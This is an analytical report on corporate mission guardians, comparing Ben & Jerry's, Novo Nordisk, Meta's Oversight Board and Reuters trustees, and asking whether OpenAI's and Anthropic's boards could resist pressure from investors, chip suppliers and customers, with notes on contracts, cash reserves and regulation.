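Most critics of mission guardians expect them to be too weak to resist investors. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but worry more about guardians who do too much. Investors can't remove such guardians, and a company can't easily reward them for doing well because nobody can measure progress towards a goal as open-ended as benefiting society.

The paper finds only three companies where self-appointed guardians could override outside investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that the first two suffered "double trouble", in which the guardians harmed investors and also set back their own mission. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end certain sales, but Zinger can now make them permanently. At OpenAI, Altman returned, most of the directors left, and several safety-minded researchers left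 later.

In May 2026, before the listing gave the founders most of the general votes, Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic looked safer because a large enough majority of shareholders could end its trust. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati both founded their own AI companies without mission guardians.

The argument rests on very few cases, and the losses to investors are hard to attribute. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results then. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

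The same facts also support the conclusion that both boards had too little practical leverage. The Ben & Jerry's directors failed partly because Unilever controlled the website, the money and the chief executive, and OpenAI's directors failed because the staff could leave. With more leverage, both boards might have got what they wanted, though investors might then have lost even more. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

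### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has almost everything the Ben & Jerry's board lacked. Through its investment company, Novo Holdings, it owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Some of those shares carry ten times the usual votes, so the foundation controls about 77% of the votes. It has its own staff, and its income comes from dividends and from investments in other companies. In 2024 Novo Holdings bought Catalent, a drug manufacturer, for $16.5 billion.

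The foundation used its power in 2025. By May, Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half in a year as its American rival Eli Lilly took market share. On 16 May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, citing the foundation's wishes as one reason. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, became a board observer. Mike Doustdar, the head of the company's international business, took over as chief executive in August.

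The foundation and the board then disagreed about how many directors to replace. The board wanted to add some new skills and keep some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change. In October the chair, the vice-chair and five other directors announced that they would not stand again. The foundation had enough votes to elect its candidates by itself, and on 14 November shareholders elected them, with Sørensen as chair.

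Replacing the chief executive and much of the board took six months. The staff did not revolt, although Doustdar announced 9,000 job cuts in September.

But the foundation was trying to make the company more competitive, which most other shareholders presumably wanted too. Fried and Reiter point out that the foundation exists to give the company a stable owner and to fund research and charity, which requires Novo Nordisk's profits. Nobody has seen it stop a profitable drug for the public's sake.

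Fried and Reiter make the same point about the chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust uses its income to support a school. Even that trust, which had most of the votes, had to back down in 2002 after it put the company up for sale to diversify its investments. Employees and local residents protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court. The trustees then voted 10–7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley.

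### Research on foundation-owned companies

Denmark has many foundation-owned companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, so researchers can compare them statistically. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School, who has studied them since the 1990s, found in his early work that they were about as profitable as other large Danish companies. This was surprising because the people who run a foundation don't personally own the business.

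Thomsen and three colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that companies owned by industrial foundations borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often than other companies. The lower turnover could mean that foundations choose good managers and support them through bad years, or that they are slow to dismiss poor ones.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for example in whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies tended to perform better when the foundation was more separate. Foundation board members who also help run the company are partly judging their own work, so a separate board can judge managers more as an outside owner would.

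This finding counts against having nine directors sit on both of OpenAI's boards, and against Novo Nordisk's 2025 decision to make Sørensen chair of the company while he still chaired the foundation. But the study can't prove that separation caused the better results, because well-run groups may be more likely to keep their boards apart.

Companies that founders give to foundations are usually already successful, which could make foundation ownership look better than it is. The studies also measure profit, survival and stability, which don't show whether a foundation would give up profit for its mission.

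### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has secure funding but narrow powers. It hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed or left up on its social networks. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays the board's members and staff. It added $150 million in 2022 and has reportedly promised more. The trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for a ruling.

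Meta therefore can't stop the members' pay right after a decision it dislikes. But the board still depends on Meta to put more money into the trust every few years, and in 2024 the board's organisation cut jobs.

Its best-known case was Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension that May but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and gave the company six months to set a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The company refused to answer seven of the 46 questions the board asked during the case, including questions about how the design of its news feed had affected the spread of Trump's posts.

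Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are only advice, and it has no power over how Meta ranks posts, which products it launches or who runs the company. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure, but could not reverse them.

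An AI company could fund its safety committee through the same kind of trust. This would protect the committee's staff from sudden cuts, but the committee would be little better off than Meta's Oversight Board if it could rule only on the questions management allowed it to consider.

### Thomson Reuters

The Reuters news agency first sold shares to the public in 1984. To stop a buyer from influencing its reporting, it gave one special share to a separate company, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company. Its directors, called trustees, protect principles from 1941 that require independent and unbiased news. If an owner they have not approved acquires 15% or more of the voting shares, the trustees can use the special share to outvote that owner to protect the principles.

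The trustees do not appear to have used it this way. The closest test came when the Canadian publisher Thomson bought Reuters in 2008. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, was to own about 53% of the combined group. The trustees approved this as an exception, and Woodbridge agreed to use its votes in support of the principles. The trustees may have won that promise because they could have blocked the deal. Woodbridge may also have made it anyway, since much of Reuters' value comes from its unbiased news.

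The special share protects Reuters from a bad owner but doesn't pay for its journalism. A commercial contract pays for part of it. When Thomson Reuters sold control of its financial-data business to investors led by Blackstone in 2018, the business agreed to pay Reuters at least $325 million a year for news for 30 years. Later chief executives of the data business can't cancel the payments simply because they dislike a story.

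### The four cases compared

| | Ben & Jerry's board | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Meta's Oversight Board | Reuters trustees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal control | Social mission and use of the brand | Most of the votes for directors | Individual posts | Can outvote an unapproved owner |
| Money | Depended on the owner | Dividends and other investments | A trust that Meta refills | No significant income from the share |
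| Staff | None of its own | Its own | Its own, paid by the trust | Little need for any in normal times |
| Security of seats | Strong until the 2025 bylaw change | Strong; the owner can't replace the foundation | Removal only for misconduct | Shareholders don't elect the trustees |
| Main test | Sales in Israel, from 2021 | Replacing the company's leaders in 2025 | Trump's suspension in 2021 | Thomson's purchase in 2008 |
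| Result | Lost the dispute, then the seats | Got its way in six months | Meta obeyed the ruling but withheld some information | Approved the buyer and got a promise |

The guardian with the most resources also had the aims closest to investors', so it is impossible to tell from these cases how much of the effect came from resources and how much from agreement with investors. Ben & Jerry's is the only one of the four cases where a guardian and an owner fought for years over something that cost the owner money. The owner won, even though the contract seemed to protect the directors well.

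### What does not carry over to AI companies

Novo Nordisk can finance itself from drug sales and still pay its foundation a dividend. OpenAI needs far more capital than it earns, so investors can ask for weaker oversight each time it raises money. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Unilever had no such opportunity to seek weaker oversight from the Ben & Jerry's board, because it already owned the whole business and had agreed to the board's powers when it acquired the company.

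Staff are also much less mobile in these industries. A Novo Nordisk scientist who joins Eli Lilly can't take the patents, factories or regulatory approvals along, and nobody can make Ben & Jerry's at another company. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, could have continued their work at Microsoft in 2023. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors may now hold back from halting a project because its engineers could take it elsewhere.

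The older guardians also had more time than OpenAI's board, which lost the support of nearly all the company's staff over one weekend. Novo Nordisk's foundation took six months to replace the company's leaders, and Facebook had six months to respond to the ruling on Trump. A delay of a few weeks would have left either company much the same.

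## Can any of these measures offset commercial dependence?

Commercial dependence is a company's need for outside capital, compute and customers. It gives investors, compute providers and customers influence over the company's decisions, even if they have no vote. OpenAI and Anthropic need more from outsiders than Novo Nordisk did, so they can't wait out a dispute for as long as it could.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an outsider has more influence over an organisation if it supplies something important, is free to withhold it, and would be hard to replace. Suppliers of advanced AI chips fit this description well. An AI company can't train a model without chips, few firms sell or rent them in bulk, and those firms can choose which customers to serve first.

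A mission-guarding board is bargaining with anyone who could withdraw something the company needs. If one of them objects to a decision, the board can hold to it only if the company could survive without them until it found a substitute. Suppose a company has $12 billion in the bank and its revenue just covers its costs. A partner that brings in $1 billion a month threatens to leave unless the board backs down. If the company needs nine months to replace the partner, it loses $9 billion and survives. If it needs 18 months, it runs out of money after a year, so the threat will probably work.

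The partner's threat may be a bluff, since carrying it out would lose the partner business too. A large cash reserve helps a board more when the chief executive joins it in resisting the partner than when the board has to resist both, because executives usually control the cash and know the partner's managers.

### What Anthropic has and what it owes

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit on 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune. Its IPO in November raised $81.3 billion, and business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026)). About $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders, and the rest, before fees, brings Anthropic's total to about $250 billion.

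The company has promised to spend much more than that on compute. Published totals range from $417 billion to over $900 billion, mostly because they count different things:

- **$417 billion** covers agreements with compute providers that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. Anthropic has also reserved capacity for 2028–2031 at an estimated $125–150 billion, which gives the $542–567 billion in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.
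- **$518 billion** is the minimum that Anthropic expected to spend with six partners over a decade, according to an earlier, confidential prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of the rest is a deal with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, that Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice.
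- **$807 billion** is an estimate by MarketWatch that mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045 as Electricity Costs* explains.
- **$895.4 billion** is Anthropic's own total of its contractual obligations, published on 2 November. It leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under deals with no fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. By 10 November the total had risen to $900.9 billion.

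When Anthropic's payments fall due matters more than their total. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and Anthropic could pay that three times over from its $250 billion. But it owes more than $450 billion by 2030, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO*, so it will need revenue or new investors to cover the rest. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October, and thezvi calculates that the business generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. For now, Anthropic depends more on its customers than on new investors.

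Many of those customers come through its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft as cloud partnerships drive*). If each of the three brings in an equal share and one stops selling the models, Anthropic would lose about $1.1 billion a month at October's rate, or $19 billion over 18 months. It could afford that, and some customers would buy directly from Anthropic.

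Losing the same company's chips would be worse. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and its customers already want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even with enough cash, Anthropic couldn't quickly replace the chips if nobody had any to spare. It has also told investors that the three cloud companies increasingly see it as a competitor and won't provide all the capacity it needs (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast, So Are Its Compute*).

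Suppliers can't easily end these deals either. In May 2026, one Anthropic deal made up over 40% of the contracted future cloud revenue Google had most recently reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. A supplier in this position is more likely to ask for concessions when Anthropic next needs capacity than to break a contract.

### Influence without votes

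Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic. Mint's *Explained* reports that its shares carry no votes and that it has no board seat or observer. These terms limit Amazon's formal control, but Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either.

Anthropic's partners have more influence through the conditions on their money. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in financing, $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

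Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion in notes (a form of debt) instead of cash rent. Notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" defined in the contract carry 13%. UA.News reports that the higher rate applies if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and that Broadcom may then be able to convert notes into shares at 85% of the market price. If Anthropic issued $10 billion of notes in such a period, it would owe an extra $400 million in interest in the first year. Converting those notes at the discount would give Broadcom shares worth almost $11.8 billion.

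A board that halts an important release could therefore make the company's debt more expensive without any investor voting. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets for Google's funding and several conversion prices in the published contracts, so outsiders can't work out how long the company could delay a release before these terms began to hurt it.

### Could the OpenAI Foundation pay for independence with its shares?

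OpenAI is not listed and publishes less about its finances. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026 and planned to spend about $180 billion in 2029. The website AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts, mostly without published cancellation terms (AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026)). This is the site's own tally, and it counts some deals at their maximum value.

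In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion through 2029. That forecast predates some of the company's largest commitments. A year later OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). That would pay for eight months of servers at its 2026 rate of spending, or two months at the rate planned for 2029. OpenAI will therefore probably have to return to investors several times, and each time they can ask for changes to its governance.

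The OpenAI Foundation could in theory reduce this dependence by selling its shares and lending the company the money. Stokel-Walker gives its stake as 26%, but that figure is from October 2025 and OpenAI has issued new shares since. Not For Private Gain estimates that the stake was worth $190 billion after the March 2026 funding round, which valued the company at $852 billion. That implies a holding of about 22%, which would be worth roughly $310 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, not counting the Foundation's warrant.

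If OpenAI's planned server spending grew at a constant percentage rate from $45 billion in 2026 to $180 billion in 2029 and stayed there in 2030, it would total about $545 billion from 2027 to 2030. The whole stake would cover 57% of that if the Foundation could sell every share at the full price.

The Foundation could not sell its $310 billion stake at full value. The sale would be almost three times the size of Anthropic's IPO and private placement combined. Buyers would want a discount for taking so many shares, and they would wonder why the owner that knows the company best was selling. At a 30% discount, the Foundation would raise about $217 billion, enough to cover 40% of the spending, and would have no shares left.

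A smaller sale would do less damage but buy less time. Suppose the Foundation sold a quarter of its stake and the price fell by 10%:

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of OpenAI | 22% | 17% |
| Value of the remaining shares | $310 billion | $209 billion |
| Cash raised | None | $70 billion |
| Share of the other votes needed to remove a company director | 86% | 80% |

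The $70 billion would pay for about a year of servers. The Foundation would keep the special shares that let it appoint the company's directors, but it would have fewer ordinary votes to protect those directors from removal. The buyers would probably care more about profit than the Foundation does.

The Foundation would also get less if it sold after a decision that investors disliked. If the price had halved, the same sale would raise only $35 billion. Selling 5% of the stake in advance would raise about $15 billion, which couldn't replace OpenAI's investors but could cover the revenue lost through a short delay.

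### What could a board afford to insist on?

The measures in this report make more difference when less is at stake.

| Decision | What objectors could withdraw | Could the measures be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay one release | Some sales, and funding that depends on revenue | Usually, if the board learns of the problem in time |
| Refuse one contract | That customer's business, and possibly its goodwill elsewhere | Often, unless the customer also supplies chips or capital |
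| Replace the chief executive | Staff, the next funding round, a partner's support | Sometimes, if partners stay neutral |
| Halt development | Nearly everything, over time | Only for a short halt, unless rivals stop too |

A delay costs these companies little compared with their resources. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Losing 5% of that to a delayed release would cost it about $850 million, or 0.3% of the roughly $250 billion it had after the flotation. The board's main difficulty would be getting the evidence before the launch date, and its own analysts and a direct reporting channel could help.

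Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent evidence about refusing a contract. After the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology, the US government designated it a national security supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California ruled in its favour, but the dispute was still under appeal when the company filed for its flotation (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*). Investors still paid more per share than the top of the range Anthropic first proposed. So an AI company can refuse a very powerful customer and keep its access to capital. But management made this decision, so the case doesn't show that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have forced an unwilling chief executive to refuse.

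Replacing the chief executive is harder because the people who object can support one another. Staff are more likely to leave if a partner offers them jobs, and investors are less likely to pay for a company whose staff are leaving. A ready successor and a guaranteed share sale would improve the board's chances, but a rich partner that backs the old chief executive could still defeat the board.

A short halt to development may be more affordable than it looks. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Customers want more than Anthropic can supply, so it could sell them some of the capacity a halt would free. Both companies also paused some training for weeks in 2026 without losing their investors, although management chose those pauses.

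A long halt is different because the company would still have bills to pay while customers moved to better models and researchers left for companies that were still training them. thezvi reads Anthropic as claiming in its filing that its business will lose to rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own AI research. A board office, law firm or succession plan would not remove this competitive pressure.

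### Reducing the dependence itself

Having several suppliers weakens the threat any one of them can make. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has written software to spread the work among them. It is also starting to lease chips directly for use in data centres run by other firms, so that it relies less on cloud companies that compete with it (UA.News). But as a result, Broadcom has become both a large supplier and a large lender. A second supplier is also little help in a shortage if it has already promised its chips to someone else.

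Cash reserves help a company withstand the loss of investors or customers. To cover 18 months of compute bills at the coming year's rate, Anthropic would need to set aside about $106 billion, which it could do after the flotation. The board should control when the company may spend the reserve, because management could otherwise use it for expansion and leave the company as dependent as before. Shareholders would object to leaving so much money idle while rivals were buying chips. Long contracts also make a reserve run out sooner, because the company has to pay for capacity even when it isn't using it.

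Contracts could protect a board's decisions more cheaply. A lender or supplier could agree that replacing the chief executive would not be grounds for ending its contract, raising its price or demanding early repayment. Contracts with revenue targets could also extend the deadline by up to six months if a safety committee ordered a delay. Under such a clause, Broadcom's higher interest rate would not apply while Anthropic fixed a dangerous model. Lenders would charge for this, and they would need to see the committee's written decision so that management couldn't blame poor sales on safety.

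Investors can also accept in writing that the mission comes first. Before 2023, OpenAI told investors in its capped-profit company that its duty to the mission took precedence over profit, and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". When the board dismissed Altman, investors pressed for his return anyway. Anthropic likewise uses its prospectus to tell buyers of its shares about the directors' duty to the public. Written terms like these make it harder to sue a board, but investors can still refuse to fund the next round, so the terms would matter more at a company that no longer needed new investment.

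### Private governance or public regulation?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and called on governments to regulate AI companies. They had first-hand experience, but only of one board, which had no staff of its own and made avoidable mistakes. OpenAI's crisis therefore shows that a strong legal position can fail, but leaves open whether a better-prepared board would have failed too.

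Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave a more general reason for doubt in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Suppose a company gives up profit to avoid polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers a high price for its shares. A small shareholder knows her choice will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so she sells, even if she would have voted against the pollution. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), published in the *Harvard Law Review*, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

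A trust or nonprofit that controls the board can block a takeover, but it doesn't control engineers or investors, and the same reasoning applies to them. Each engineer considering a rival's offer, and each fund considering a new round, decides alone and has little effect on the mission. This fits Jesse Fried's description of OpenAI. He told Gioino that once the company needed money, nobody was free to choose the best structure for it, only "the best that could have been done, given the constraints".

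Defenders can reply that critics expect too much of these structures. Anthropic's prospectus describes its trust as a body to "help ensure" that the company balances its goals responsibly (Anthropic), which is a modest claim. Fried is generally a sceptic, but before the flotation he expected Anthropic's guardians to "push things in a certain direction" without going too far. He also thought that having to win their agreement could slow the company down. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

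A mission-guarding board with only marginal influence could plausibly still do some good. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models without a revolt, and small improvements to many releases could prevent real harm. But a company rarely needs such a board to secure a two-week delay. The founders of these structures worried about a time when safety would be very expensive, and a board with so little influence would probably lose then.

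Supporters of regulation want the law to supply the missing leverage, mainly by binding rivals too. Suppose a two-month safety delay costs a company $3 billion, $2.5 billion of it from business lost to competitors. If the law makes competitors pass the same test, most of those customers have little reason to switch, and the delay costs closer to $500 million. Dario Amodei's position also depends on what rivals do. He wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve, as Observer reports, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

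California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require official approval before a release. A stricter law could be slow, badly drafted or out of date within a year, and regulators would depend on the companies for much of their information. Governments also have their own interests and might not always use power over releases for safety. The Pentagon, for example, penalised Anthropic for restricting what its models could do.

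Regulation could also strengthen existing boards. A law could require a safety committee's signature before a company releases a highly capable model, and bar enforcement of any contract term that penalises the company for a delay the committee ordered. Investors couldn't bargain such a rule away in a funding round, and a partner couldn't expect a new chief executive to ignore it. But a committee that sided with management could still sign whatever management gave it, so the law would have to specify who chooses its members.
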